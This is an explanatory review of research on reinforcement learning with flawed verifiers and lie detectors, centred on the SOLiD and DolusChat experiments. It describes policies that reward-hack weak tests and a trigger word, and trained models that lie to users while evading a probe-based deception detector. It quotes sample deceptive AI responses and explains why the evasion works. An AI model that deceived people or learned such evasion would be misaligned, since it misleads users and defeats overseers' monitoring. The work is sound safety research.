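Most of the controlled studies also rely on errors that researchers planted, but Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, used errors that already existed in a set of tests. MBPP, a popular set of Python problems, comes with about three tests per problem, and wrong programs often pass them. Another project has added roughly 105 extra tests per problem. Zhang trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 problems, using the original tests as the reward in five runs and the extra tests in another five.

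The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training, but on held-out problems the two versions differed by only 0.20 points (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74). The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests did not grow over 400 steps, or when training continued to 800. Nearly half of those programs were wrong, and the rest failed because of faults in the extra tests or similar problems. Rewarded errors also did not grow when two other model families were trained.

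The policy had some incentive to learn these errors. In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, every program that passed them failed the extra tests, so training reinforced only wrong programs. But untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, and training did not make them more common. Zhang interprets this to mean that the weak tests failed to correct existing mistakes but did not teach new ones. The experiments covered small models and short training runs, so longer training could produce a different result.

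These errors may differ from "python", which worked on every problem, because a wrong program that passes the tests for one MBPP problem is useless on the next. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested this idea in *Wrong the Same Way*, using a tiny transformer with about 100,000 parameters that learned 64 multiplication problems. Their verifier always accepted exactly one wrong answer per problem, so its error rate was fixed while they varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

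In an experiment by Li and colleagues, about 13% of the answers the verifier accepted before training were wrong. Training reduced that to 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer. When all 64 problems shared the same wrong answer, the rate ended at 16% on average, with large differences between runs. With a learning rate three times higher, the shared error rose by 60 points, while the separate ones still declined. This happens because all the problems use the same weights. Training on a problem whose verifier accepts the wrong answer makes that answer more likely on every problem, and training on one whose verifier rejects it makes it less likely. When each problem had its own copy of the model, the number of problems sharing the error no longer mattered.

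They also compared two repairs to a verifier that had both kinds of error: removing the shared wrong answer, or removing the same number of separate errors. Removing the shared answer left the model 8 points more accurate than the other repair at the standard learning rate, and 38 points more accurate at the higher one. They suggest this difference may explain why earlier studies disagree, but they have not tested that hypothesis on a full-size language model.

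### Collapse with a positive J

For random errors, a J above zero guarantees that wrong answers become less common. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that this guarantee can fail badly when the policy can exploit the errors. They had Qwen2-0.5B rewrite sequences of digits according to rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits of each answer. Each prompt included a hint with the last two digits right and the others wrong, so copying it always earned the reward.

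The model was first trained on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% copied hints and 40% answers that the verifier would reject. On this mixture, the verifier accepts all correct answers and 30/70, or 43%, of wrong ones, so J is about 0.57. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. By then it accepted more than 99% of wrong answers, so J was just above zero. J was never negative, because the verifier never rejected a correct answer.

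The replicator argument breaks down here because it treats all wrong answers alike. In fact the copied hints always earned 1 and the other wrong answers always earned 0, so an average over the two says little about either. Moya and colleagues derive a separate condition for when accepted errors grow relative to correct answers, assuming that the verifier accepts every correct answer:

(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q × |s_H − s_G|² > 0

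Here s_G, s_H and s_N are the directions in which the weights must move to make correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers more likely, respectively, and q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The second term is never negative. It grows with q because errors that are already common contribute more to each update, so an increase in accepted errors can lead to further increases. The first term can have either sign, and is positive if the weight changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers.

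They also prove that nothing recorded in training can reveal the problem if the only information about correctness comes from the verifier, because the rewards, gradients and sampled responses would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. Checking some of the accepted answers helped. When the team audited a quarter of them and used the results to correct the updates, the model ended with 95.2% correct answers. SOLiD uses its careful labels on flagged responses instead, so it would need extra labels on the responses that pass to find out how many are lies.

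Egashira and colleagues tried the simpler remedy of using a perfect verifier on some training steps. When they used it on one step in ten, most runs that had plateaued were only delayed. They needed it on every second step to prevent the collapse with "python". Even then, the models usually kept the trigger word and combined it with correct reasoning. That compromise isn't possible when a detector misses a lie, because a response can keep the wording that fools the detector but can't be both a lie and the truth.

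### False acceptances and false rejections

False rejections and false acceptances might not be equally harmful at the same J. At a J of 0.3, Rad and colleagues found that the policy solved 16.0% of problems when the verifier's only errors were false rejections and 14.6% when they were false acceptances. Gupta and Joshi cite this result when they conclude that false acceptances are worse.

Rad and colleagues' theory supports the result because learning speed depends on J/σ. On a problem that the policy gets right 12.8% of the time, σ is about 0.19 with false rejections only and 0.44 with false acceptances only, so learning is more than twice as fast with false rejections. The order reverses once the policy gets more than half of its answers right. Rad and colleagues give a different reason, which is that wrong answers disappear at a different rate when there are no false rejections. But in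 their equations that rate is faster, which would favour the verifier that only makes false acceptances.

Other results on random errors are mixed. In the arithmetic experiments, Qwen lost slightly more from false acceptances, while OLMo lost much more from false rejections. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Mitsuhashi and colleagues, using school mathematics problems, also found random false rejections more damaging.

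The evidence is clearer for systematic errors. A verifier that rejected nearly every correct answer only delayed training, whereas one that accepted "python" destroyed it. Arunkumar and colleagues found the same asymmetry with graded scores. They trained models of about 4 billion parameters to explain why an access policy had allowed or blocked a request. A program can calculate exactly how good such an explanation is. One flawed verifier checked that the cited reasons were sufficient but did not penalise irrelevant ones. The policy learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three mattered. The verifier scored the explanations at 0.94, while their true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. With an exact reward, the true score rose to 0.87.

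Among the verifiers tested, those that overrated explanations did 2.3 times as much damage as those that underrated them, for the same amount of error in ranking good explanations above bad ones (95% interval 1.7 to 7.3). A second implementation gave a ratio of 3.2 (interval 1.0 to 10.5), so the evidence that overrating does more damage is stronger than the evidence for how much more.

### Error rates during training

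Random errors have a fixed rate by definition, but the rate of systematic errors changes as the policy's answers change, often quickly. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the verifier stayed the same throughout training. When it accepted near misses, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose to almost 100% by about step 50. When it rejected English, the share of correct answers it rejected fell from nearly 100% as the models found ways around the rule.

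Gupta and Joshi consider this a general risk but admit that the evidence is limited. For verifiers that compare answers with a key, they call it a hypothesis. Their main evidence comes from a verifier without a key, which rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model and only 17% from a strong one, but that comparison did not involve reinforcement learning. Zhang's leaky tests are a counterexample, since the share of accepted errors stayed flat. A lie detector's TPR, measured on a test set before training, could therefore fall a great deal or hardly at all during training.

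### From verifiers to lie detectors

In RLVR, a correct answer and a wrong answer that the verifier accepts both earn 1. With a lie detector, a missed lie may earn more than the truth, as it does under Cundy and Gleave's payoffs, and the sign of J then no longer determines the direction of training. A detector that catches 30% of lies at random and raises no false alarms has a J of 0.3. A verifier with the same J would steer a policy towards correct answers. But under Cundy and Gleave's payoffs, the average lie earns 1.1 and the truth earns 1, so a policy trained with this detector would drift towards lying. The replicator argument still works for random errors if we replace J with the average reward for the truth minus the average reward for a lie.

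The unequal rewards also remove a safeguard. With "Certainly", learning stopped when every response was acceptable, because they all scored the same. In a group of truthful responses and missed lies, the missed lies would still score highest, so training would keep making them more common. Experiments with verifiers may therefore understate the risk.

They may overstate it in another respect. The arithmetic models could solve only about a fifth of the problems at first, so a trigger word was much easier to learn than the right answer. A policy that lies about something in its own prompt can usually state the truth already, so training can reinforce honest answers as well as undetected lies from the first step.

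Whether a policy can learn to exploit a lie detector's misses depends largely on whether they resemble "python" or the scattered errors in MBPP. A probe applies the same weights to every response, so wording that lowers its score on one prompt may well lower it on others, which would make its errors more like "python". But none of these studies measured how widely a lie detector's misses are shared across prompts.

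The training setups differ too. All of these experiments used on-policy training with the verifier's verdict as the reward, so their results are weaker evidence about DPO, or about SOLiD, which uses a separate reward model.

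## The first controlled experiment with a lie detector in the labelling step

Experiments with verifiers leave open whether a policy can find and exploit the lies that a lie detector misses. Cundy and Gleave tested this directly in a paper released in May 2025 and presented at NeurIPS later that year. They trained policies on labels from detectors with different true positive rates and measured how often each policy lied. The outcome to avoid was a policy that kept lying and also learned to evade the detector, which Cundy points out would leave the developer worse off than before training.

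### The DolusChat dataset

Cundy and Gleave built DolusChat to tell lies from honest answers at scale. The dataset contains 65,000 invented conversations between a user and an AI system. Each entry has a system prompt that mixes one sensitive fact with harmless ones, followed by a question from the user and two responses, one truthful and one deceptive.

In one entry, the AI system is an app that generates culturally authentic content. Its system prompt records that the project has had a serious setback, because focus groups often find the content insensitive or stereotyped. A manager preparing for a board meeting emails to ask how the work is going. The truthful response reports the problem, while the deceptive one announces "groundbreaking progress" and adds that nobody could tell the app's content from the work of cultural experts.

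A language model wrote the entries from outlines that specified the setting, the reason for the lie and its type (omission, fabrication, exaggeration or minimisation). The AI system might lie to avoid punishment, to gain influence or to spare the user's feelings, and in some entries a hacker forces it to lie. Cundy and Gleave asked for lies that a reasonable person could recognise with the full context and unlimited time, but might miss at a glance. This fits their assumption that careful labellers catch lies that cheap ones miss. They also asked the model to avoid scenarios in which outsiders ask about confidential business, since an honest assistant could decline to answer.

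They set aside 3,250 entries for the detector and another 3,250 for testing the finished policies. The other 58,500 were for preference learning.

### The SOLiD procedure

Most of the experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. Once the detector is ready, the procedure has five steps:

1. Run both responses in each pair through the original Llama model and score them with the detector.
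2. Send flagged responses to the careful labeller and the rest to the cheap one, then turn the two payoffs into a label that marks one response as chosen and the other as rejected.
3. Fine-tune Llama on the chosen responses, in one pass through the data. The result is the reference model.
4. Train a reward model on the labelled pairs, in four passes.
5. Train the reference model further with GRPO, using the reward model's scores and a KL penalty with β at 0.1.

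DPO replaces steps 4 and 5 with two passes through the labelled pairs and uses no reward model. In a GRPO run, the policy generated 150,000 responses of at most 103 tokens each. The whole sequence took about 16 hours on two H100 processors with GRPO and about 6 hours with DPO. The published results come from about 100 such experiments.

The detector separated the dataset's lies from its truthful responses very well, with an AUROC of 0.993. Cundy and Gleave also tried a detector that used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates activations into a long list of features with written descriptions. They picked 1,598 features whose descriptions mentioned deception or related ideas. This detector reached an AUROC of only 0.903 and also did worse than the simpler probe with just 300 labelled examples, so they kept the probe.

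Most lies in the dataset scored extremely close to 1, so the thresholds had to be very high. Flagging every response that scored above 0.999 caught only about 80% of lies. A lie that scored 0.99 would pass at that threshold, even though such a score is far from what an honest response should get.

Cundy and Gleave varied the TPR by moving the threshold and left the probe unchanged. Since false alarms do not affect the labels under ordinary SOLiD, the sweep isolates the effect of missed lies. They chose the thresholds using 325 of the detector's entries, and the sweep doesn't reach very low TPRs because even a threshold that raised no false alarms on those entries caught 50–60% of lies.

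### How often the policies lied

With GRPO, the lying rate changed abruptly with the TPR. The policies were mostly honest when the detector caught more than about 90% of lies, but they lied in more than 85% of their responses when it caught less than roughly 70–75%. DPO policies also lied more as the TPR fell, but the increase was gradual, and their lying rate stayed below 25% at realistic TPRs.

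Cundy and Gleave examined three of the policies more closely on 100 test prompts. The table compares their lying rates with two figures that follow from the payoffs, in which the truth earns 1:

| Algorithm | TPR during labelling | Average payoff of a lie | Labels that favour the lie | Responses that were lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | −0.85 | 15% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 0.29 | 38% | 93% |
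| DPO | 82% | −0.46 | 23% | 15% |

The original Llama model lied in about 22% of its responses. A manual check found that most of these lies were either trivial or followed a system prompt saying that outsiders had taken control and were forcing the assistant to lie. GRPO with the sensitive detector thus made the model more honest than the original, while GRPO with the weaker detector made it lie almost every time.

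Another language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, judged whether each response was truthful or deceptive. Cundy and Gleave labelled 100 responses themselves and agreed with GPT-4o on 91. After reviewing the nine disagreements, they decided that three were their own mistakes.

Later evidence suggests that the judge missed some lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the 2025 instructions for GPT-4o with new ones that explicitly count omissions as deceptive and allow a third verdict, "ambiguous". They applied both to responses from a policy they had trained at a TPR of 0.7. The judge classed 57.5% of the responses as deceptive under the old instructions and 74.0% under the new ones. A person who did not know either verdict read the 33 responses where the verdicts differed and judged 28 deceptive. Many of these 28 played down a problem, left out the system's own responsibility or changed the subject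 to good news.

The discrepancy was smaller for the original model, at 23.5% against 30.0%, and the human reader's judgements favoured the new instructions less clearly. So the old judge was worst at recognising lies from a policy that had trained under pressure to deceive. The lying rates from 2025 are probably too low, even for the policies that look honest. But lying rates still depended on the TPR when Hollinsworth and colleagues switched judges.

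### Why the averages predicted honesty

At a TPR of about 68%, J was also about 0.68, and the average lie earned about one point less than the truth. Every detector in the sweep had a TPR well above the break-even value of 1/3. Both the theory of random errors and the payoff calculation therefore predicted that all the policies would become honest.

Both calculations assume that the detector catches the policy's lies as often as it catches the lies in the dataset. Lying earns more reward than honesty only if the detector misses more than two-thirds of the policy's lies. Cundy and Gleave found that it missed nearly all the lies from the GRPO policy in the 57% row, although its TPR on the dataset had not changed. Almost every response from this policy scored below the threshold they had used for labelling, so its lies would have earned close to the full +2.

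The policy evaded the detector on test prompts it had not trained on, so it had evidently learned a way of lying that worked across many prompts. The detector's misses look more like the "python" trigger than like the scattered errors in MBPP.

### What the reward model had to learn

The policy can learn to evade the detector only through the reward model, which is trained on fewer missed lies as the TPR rises. The preference data contain about 25,000 missed lies at a TPR of 57% and about 2,900 at 95%.

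Cundy and Gleave tested whether this shortage of examples matters by using a more powerful reward model, the one they trained directly on the payoffs. For each response, this "categorical" model predicted the probability of each of a few fixed rewards, and the policy received their probability-weighted average. With unlimited data, it should arrive at the same answer as the ordinary reward model, but it needs fewer examples.

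If a shortage of examples keeps policies honest at high TPRs, policies trained with the categorical model should lie more at the same TPR, and they did. In the appendix reporting this test, GRPO policies became mostly honest only above a TPR of about 75%, compared with about 60% with the ordinary reward model. The size of the difference is uncertain because the main text puts this threshold at 70–75% for the ordinary model.

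The result implies that whether a TPR is safe depends on the rest of the training setup. Improving the reward model or collecting more preference data may make it easier for the policy to find the detector's weaknesses. The TPR needed for an honest policy would then rise, even though the detector had not changed.

Cundy and Gleave doubt that the categorical model's recall, the share of missed lies that it identified, is the whole explanation, because recall rose much less than the policy's lying rate. When the TPR fell from 88% to 70%, recall rose from about 35% to 55%, while the lying rate rose from about 25% to 90%.

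The formula for the optimal policy suggests one way that a small change in the reward model could have such a large effect. Suppose the categorical model recognises a response as a lie, and assigns a probability p that the detector missed it. The predicted reward is:

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

This is higher than 1, the reward for the truth, when p is above 2/3. Suppose a policy starts out lying 22% of the time and all its lies on a prompt get the same p. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy lies about 4% of the time if p is 0.60 and about 77% of the time if p is 0.75. A moderate increase in the reward model's confidence can therefore make a mostly honest policy mostly deceptive, if the increase takes p past 2/3.

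Recall may also be the wrong thing to measure. It measures the share of missed lies in the dataset that the reward model can recognise, but a policy can exploit the detector with just one kind of missed lie, if the reward model scores it highly and the policy can produce it on most prompts.

### Why GRPO found the missed lies and DPO did not

GRPO and DPO used the same prompts and the same labels, so the difference in lying comes from the algorithms. Cundy and Gleave attribute this difference to exploration. GRPO compares several responses to the same prompt, so any difference in score must come from the responses.

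DPO trains on only one lie and one truthful response for each prompt. If the label favours the lie, the reason could be the lie's wording, its subject or chance, and the data contain no second version of the same lie to compare it with. This makes it hard for the policy to learn what distinguishes the lies the detector misses from those it flags.

That explanation is incomplete, because the reward model in the GRPO runs learned from the same single pairs, with the same ambiguity, and still learned enough about missed lies for the policies to exploit. The more important difference is probably that only GRPO searches. Its policy tries out thousands of texts and can move towards any that the reward model scores highly, including lies unlike those in the dataset.

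The DPO policies seem to have learned how often labellers prefer lies, but not which lies would escape detection. The share of labels that favour the lie falls steadily as the TPR rises, and the DPO policies' lying rate fell gradually too. A policy that copied the labels at a TPR of 82% would lie 23% of the time, and the DPO policy in the table lied 15% of the time. The GRPO policies' lying rates were much further from the share of labels favouring lies, far above it at a TPR of 57% and below it at 95%.

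Choosing DPO for its honesty may mean accepting lower-quality responses. Cundy and Gleave note that DPO usually performs worse than GRPO, although not normally by this much. An algorithm that is bad at finding lies the detector misses may also be bad at finding other high-reward responses, including better honest answers. DolusChat has no measure of how helpful a truthful response is, so the experiment cannot show how much quality a developer would lose by choosing DPO.

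### Detector scores after training

Cundy and Gleave compared the detector's scores for responses from the three policies in the table with its scores for the dataset's responses to the same prompts. The honest GRPO policy's scores were much like those of the dataset's truthful responses. The deceptive GRPO policy's scores resembled neither those of the truthful responses nor those of the lies. Nearly all of them were below the threshold used in training, but many were still much higher than those of truthful responses. A lower threshold would therefore catch many of these lies, but it would also cause more false alarms.

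The way SOLiD produces its labels probably explains the gap. The payoff depends only on the detector's verdict, so once a lie scores below the threshold, lowering its score further, to the level of a truthful response, doesn't increase the payoff.

For the prompt about the virtual museum, the dataset's truthful response scored about 0.00000002. Cundy and Gleave also sampled three responses from a GRPO policy. One that admitted part of the truth scored about 0.000002, an evasive one about 0.0006 and a direct lie about 0.12. All three scores were low enough to pass, but even the lowest was about 100 times that of the truthful response.

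A lower threshold would be less useful against the DPO policy. Its responses also scored higher than the dataset's truthful responses, but 85% of the policy's responses were honest, so many of the extra flags would fall on honest responses. A flag on the GRPO policy would almost always be correct because that policy lied 93% of the time.

### Limits of the design

The simulated cheap labeller equally favours every lie the detector misses, however clumsy, and the simulated careful labeller always recognises a lie. Real labellers would favour some missed lies much more than others and would sometimes notice a lie without the detector's help. Cundy and Gleave suggest that later studies could use people, or small language models that would be fooled by some of the lies.

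The comparisons were also unusual. Every pair contained one lie and one truthful response, whereas ordinary preference data would mostly compare responses without regard to honesty. The two responses in a pair could also go to different labellers, but in practice one person would normally compare them side by side. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept both features in their follow-up but list them as unrealistic. If most pairs contained no lie, the reward model would have fewer examples of missed lies to learn from, but it is unclear how much this would protect the policy.

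The experiment also does not measure helpfulness, so it leaves out the main reason for employing cheap labellers. They can tell a good honest answer from a poor one, for instance by reporting whether a suggestion solved their problem. If they could not, a developer could train on a small number of careful labels and ignore the rest. A policy with real tasks to get better at might have less to gain from lying, or it might lie to hide its failures, and results on DolusChat cannot show which is true.

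All of the results come from one dataset. Cundy and Gleave expect the TPR, the KL penalty and the amount of exploration to matter on other data too, but they expect policies to turn deceptive at a different TPR. The detector was also trained on the same kind of entries it later judged, so it would probably have a lower TPR on unfamiliar kinds of lie. The responses were short answers that contradicted or concealed something in the prompt, and the long coding transcripts that Cundy gives as a reason for using detectors are much harder to check.

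Finally, the 8-billion-parameter policies started from a fairly honest model, which Meta had trained as an assistant. According to Cundy and Gleave, fine-tuning it on the chosen responses did not make it lie much more, even when more than a third of those responses were lies. The KL penalty then held the policy close to this model, and at a TPR of about 68% a stronger penalty reduced lying considerably. Other reference models can be less honest. When Hollinsworth and colleagues applied the 2025 judging instructions to their own, at a TPR of 70%, it lied in 39% of its responses.

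Cundy and Gleave also trained models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, which became mostly honest at true positive rates above 90%. Models of that size often give deceptive responses before training, but Hollinsworth and colleagues note that small models tend to make up content that is not in the prompt, which may explain some of these responses. A model that already lied strategically would be a harder test, because a KL penalty would then keep the policy close to its original, deceptive behaviour.

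## The same experiment on models of up to 405 billion parameters

Cundy and Gleave trained models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, but their results varied too much to show a clear effect of size. Many models in use are far larger, and there were reasons to expect SOLiD to work either better or worse on them. Hollinsworth and colleagues, including Cundy and Gleave, repeated the experiment on eleven models, the largest with 405 billion parameters. They presented the work at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026.

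### Why the effect of scale was unclear

Lie detectors tend to work better on larger models. Cundy and Gleave fitted their probe on four sizes of Llama, and its AUROC rose from 0.981 at 1 billion parameters to 0.995 at 70 billion. Cooney and colleagues prompted 31 models to lie and found that each detector's accuracy rose with a general index of capability, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. Boxo and colleagues offer a possible reason. In models below 3 billion parameters, they could ruin a probe's accuracy by removing a few directions from the activations, whereas larger models had tens to hundreds of directions related to deception.

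But reward models also improve with size. Larger models generally need fewer examples to learn a pattern, so Cundy and Gleave expected a larger reward model to learn what missed lies look like even when the detector misses very few. A TPR high enough to keep a small policy honest might therefore be too low for a large one. Hollinsworth and colleagues add that a more capable policy might be better at exploiting what the reward model has learned.

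Their design mostly tests this second group of effects. They set the detector's threshold separately for each model to reach the same TPRs, so a better detector could not catch more of the dataset's lies. It could only raise fewer false alarms, and false alarms do not affect the labels under ordinary SOLiD. A developer who fixed the false positive rate instead would get a higher TPR on larger models, a further benefit that these results do not capture.

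### Eleven models from two families

Hollinsworth and colleagues ran the SOLiD procedure on DolusChat with five Llama 3 models (1, 3, 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters) and six Qwen 3 models (0.6 to 32 billion), at TPRs from 0.6 to 0.99. They ran the main experiments three times, changing only the random seed, but could use only one seed at 405 billion parameters.

To fit the largest model on a single server with eight H100 processors, the researchers stored its original weights at 4 bits per number instead of 16 and trained only a smaller set of added weights. The main Llama comparison mixes the two formats, with the 1B and 3B models at 16 bits and the others at 4. This difference probably didn't cause the trend, because the 70B model gave the same results in both formats, within the error bars.

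For reinforcement learning, they replaced GRPO with a variant called CISPO. To save time, they generated each batch of responses while the previous update was still running, so the responses always came from a slightly outdated policy. CISPO corrects for this by weighting the text according to how much more or less likely the current policy is to generate it than the outdated one was, and it caps the weights so that a few extreme cases cannot dominate an update. Each policy generated about 220,000 responses in training, and an automatic controller adjusted the KL penalty so that every model could move about equally far from its reference model.

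### Fewer undetected lies from larger models

The main measure is the undetected deception rate, the share of a policy's responses to 200 test prompts that GPT-4o classifies as deceptive and the detector scores below 0.999. For Llama policies trained at a true positive rate of 0.99, the undetected deception rate fell from 34% at 1 billion parameters to 14% at 405 billion.

Hollinsworth and colleagues checked for a trend with the Jonckheere-Terpstra test, which detects whether a quantity tends to fall as size increases, without assuming how fast. For Llama, the decline was significant at all five TPRs, but only marginally at the lower ones (p = 0.041), where it depended on the single run at 405 billion parameters. At TPRs of 0.8 and above, it remained significant when they left that model out (p ≤ 0.003). The Qwen results were noisier, with a clear decline at TPRs of 0.9 and 0.99 (p < 0.001)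 but no significant trend at 0.7 or below.

The evidence for a decline comes mainly from the models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the 405B model adds little to it. At TPRs of 0.9 and above, the 70B policies already had undetected deception rates of roughly 10–20%, so the 405B model's 14% may not be an improvement. That rate was also measured on only 200 responses, which gives it a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, not counting differences between training runs.

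### From the detector to the reward model to the policy

Under SOLiD, the detector affects reinforcement learning only through the labels. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore measured how much each reward model favoured missed lies, using responses that it had not seen in training. Their preference score is the probability that a randomly chosen missed lie gets a higher reward than a randomly chosen honest response:

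preference score = P(R(missed lie) > R(honest response))

A score of 0.5 means the reward model has no overall preference, while at 0.7 the missed lie would win 70% of such comparisons. A high score is bad for honesty because it means the reward model has learned the cheap labeller's preference for missed lies.

As the detector's TPR rose, the preference score fell, and policies trained on reward models with lower scores told fewer undetected lies. The correlation between the score and the undetected deception rate, calculated separately for each model, ranged from 0.73 to 0.94 for Qwen and from 0.52 to 0.87 for Llama.

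The evidence for cause and effect is weaker for the second link than for the first. The experimenters chose the TPR, so they can attribute changes in the reward model to it. But they did not vary the preference score independently, and the TPR could also have affected the policy through the reference model, because the same labels determine which responses that model learns from.

The definition of a missed lie also complicates the first link. To compare runs, the team counted a lie as missed if it scored below 0.999, whatever threshold they had used for labelling. In the 2025 study, a threshold of 0.999 caught about 80% of the dataset's lies. If that still holds, a fifth of the lies count as missed in every run. At a labelling TPR of 0.99, however, only one lie in 100 escaped the careful labeller. So 19 out of every 20 lies that count as missed had in fact been flagged and marked down. We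 can work out what a perfect reward model would score if it gave every response its exact payoff:

| TPR during labelling | Lies that count as missed | Of these, share missed during labelling | Preference score of a perfect reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6–0.8 | 20% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 20% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 20% | 5% | 0.05 |

Hollinsworth and colleagues say the score falls because there are few missed lies to learn from at high TPRs. Judging by the table, the score would probably fall even without this shortage, because the reward model would be learning its labels correctly. The score still shows which way the reward pushes the policy, but at high TPRs it is weak evidence of whether the reward model can recognise the few lies that got past the detector.

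The same problem affects the comparison between reward model sizes. At TPRs of 0.8 and below, larger reward models had significantly higher preference scores, as Cundy and Gleave had feared. Higher TPRs showed no significant trend, but a better reward model wouldn't necessarily score higher at those TPRs. So the results don't rule out that large reward models learn which lies the detector misses even at a TPR of 0.99.

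### Why larger models lied less

At a TPR of 0.8, larger Llama models had reward models that favoured missed lies more, yet their policies told fewer undetected lies. The chain can explain why a better detector leads to a more honest policy, but not why a larger model does.

Hollinsworth and colleagues attribute the difference to the reference models, which are more honest at larger sizes. The original models, before any of this training, show the same pattern. The judge classed about 80% of responses from the smallest models as deceptive and less than 20% of responses from the largest.

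Other evidence suggests that model size doesn't reliably predict honesty. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) measured deception in open models that were not instructed to deceive. Larger models tended to deceive less, but size accounted for only about a third of the variation (R² of 0.336 and 0.360 on two measures). Newer versions of a model were sometimes more deceptive than older ones. A large model that starts out deceptive might therefore not show the benefit that Hollinsworth and colleagues found.

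Starting honesty cannot fully explain the decline either, because it should help at every TPR, but the decline was weak or absent at the lowest TPRs. Larger reward models' stronger preference for missed lies probably cancelled much of the advantage there. At TPRs of 0.9 and above, reinforcement learning also reduced the larger models' undetected deception rates below those of their reference models, so the training itself seems to have made them more honest.

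### The meaning of "undetected"

A detector that catches 99% of lies can leave a policy with 34% undetected deception because the two figures cover different lies and use different thresholds. The 99% is the share of the dataset's lies that score above the labelling threshold, while the 34% counts the policy's own lies that score below 0.999.

The fixed threshold lets the team compare policies trained at different TPRs, but it doesn't measure how often a policy evaded the detector at the threshold used in its training. If 0.999 corresponds to a TPR of about 0.8, the labelling threshold for a TPR of 0.99 must be lower. During labelling, the detector would then have flagged some of the lies counted in the 14% and 34% figures, so those figures would overstate evasion. At a TPR of 0.6, the fixed threshold understates evasion, because a lie can score above 0.999 and still fall below the labelling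 threshold.

In one published example, hackers had used an autonomous vehicle to spread a false story about safety violations at an airline. When a user asked for news, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen policy repeated the story as fact. The detector scored this lie 0.900, which still counted as undetected. A truthful response from the same model scored 0.512, so a threshold between the two scores would have caught the lie without flagging the truthful response.

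For some other lies, no threshold would separate the lie from the truth. In one test prompt, an activist asks how plans for a protest are going, and the AI system has information that her personal data has leaked to the company she is protesting against. One 70B policy's response warned her about police patrols and counter-protesters but left out the leak, and it scored 0.0009. A response from another policy, trained at a higher TPR, disclosed the leak and scored 0.0043.

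Better detectors on larger models may not help much with subtle lies that models tell without being instructed to deceive. Hollinsworth and colleagues calculated how often such a lie scored higher than the honest response to the same prompt. With a probe trained on DolusChat, the rate was 0.54 for the 8B model and 0.53 for the 70B model, where 0.5 is chance. A probe trained on each model's own responses did somewhat better, at 0.61 and 0.72.

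The undetected deception rate falls both when a policy lies less and when its lies become easier to detect. This ambiguity matters less for the main result because, at TPRs of 0.9 and above, few responses were lies that scored over 0.999. The decline in the rate with model size therefore mostly reflects more honest policies.

### The judge

GPT-4o classified each response as deceptive or not. Its labels matched those of one human annotator on 43 of 50 responses, or 86% (95% confidence interval 76–94%). Two annotators choosing at random between two equally likely labels would agree half the time, so 86% is 72% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

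All 50 responses came from the dataset rather than from trained policies, which often lie more subtly. The team's human check of policy responses covered only those where the old and new judging instructions disagreed, so it could not reveal lies that both sets of instructions missed.

The stricter instructions, which count omissions as deception, probably did not create the trend with size, because the rates fell with size under both versions when the team applied them to the original models. The two versions largely agreed on the very small and very large models, and differed mainly on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

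The new figures are still not directly comparable with those from 2025, because the studies differ in both measurement and training:

| | Cundy and Gleave | Hollinsworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Headline rate | All deceptive responses | Deceptive responses that score below 0.999 |
| Judge's options | Truthful or deceptive | Truthful, deceptive or ambiguous |
| Test prompts | 3,250 | 200 |
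| Reinforcement learning | GRPO | CISPO |
| Passes over the data for the reward model | 4 | 2 |

The first two differences partly offset each other, because leaving out detected lies lowers the lie rate and counting omissions raises it. Even under the old instructions, the 8B policy that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained at a TPR of 0.7 lied in 57.5% of its responses, whereas Cundy and Gleave's policies lied in more than 85% at similar TPRs. The new results also show a more gradual slope instead of the sudden jump of 2025. Hollinsworth and colleagues think the most likely causes are how they controlled the KL penalty and the shorter training of the reward model.

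### Two checks for hidden evasion

A policy might get high rewards by learning a style instead of becoming honest. To check for this, the team had GPT-4o rate batches of responses from 0 to 1 for odd text, such as repeated or nonsensical words, and for formulaic structure, such as identical openings. The average of the two ratings was usually below 0.35 and did not rise with the TPR, so the more honest policies had not simply learned a template.

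The smallest Qwen model showed the clearest shortcut. Nearly all its responses opened with "Unfortunately", usually followed by "I must inform you" or "I must disclose". Many were truthful. In one, the model disclosed that a factory employed children under 14, then added that there was a maintenance plan for the next week. The model seems to have learned that this opening gets a high reward whatever follows it. Cundy and Gleave had used the same word in the clumsy handwritten lie that fooled their detector. Larger Llama models had lower ratings, while the trend for Qwen was noisier.

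This check can find gibberish and templates, but because it rates style, it would not detect a policy that had learned to leave out bad news while writing fluent, varied text.

The other check was whether probing the policy's own activations would change the results, since all the detector scores come from the original model reading the policy's text. For the 8B and 70B Llama models, the team trained a new probe on each policy's activations and recalculated the undetected deception rate. The new probes gave the same rates as the original ones, within the error bars, at every TPR.

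So reading the original model's activations did not make the policies look better than they were. But the team otherwise trained the new probe as before, on examples from the dataset. A probe trained on the evasive lies the policies had learned to tell might have caught more of them, but the team did not report testing one.

### What the experiment leaves out

Every lie in the study can be detected from the conversation, because the system prompt contains the fact that the response denies or omits. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor reading the text could easily spot such lies and would do better than a probe. A probe would be more useful when the text doesn't contain the evidence, for example when a model lies about something it learned in training. The study does not test such lies, so the favourable trend may not hold for them.

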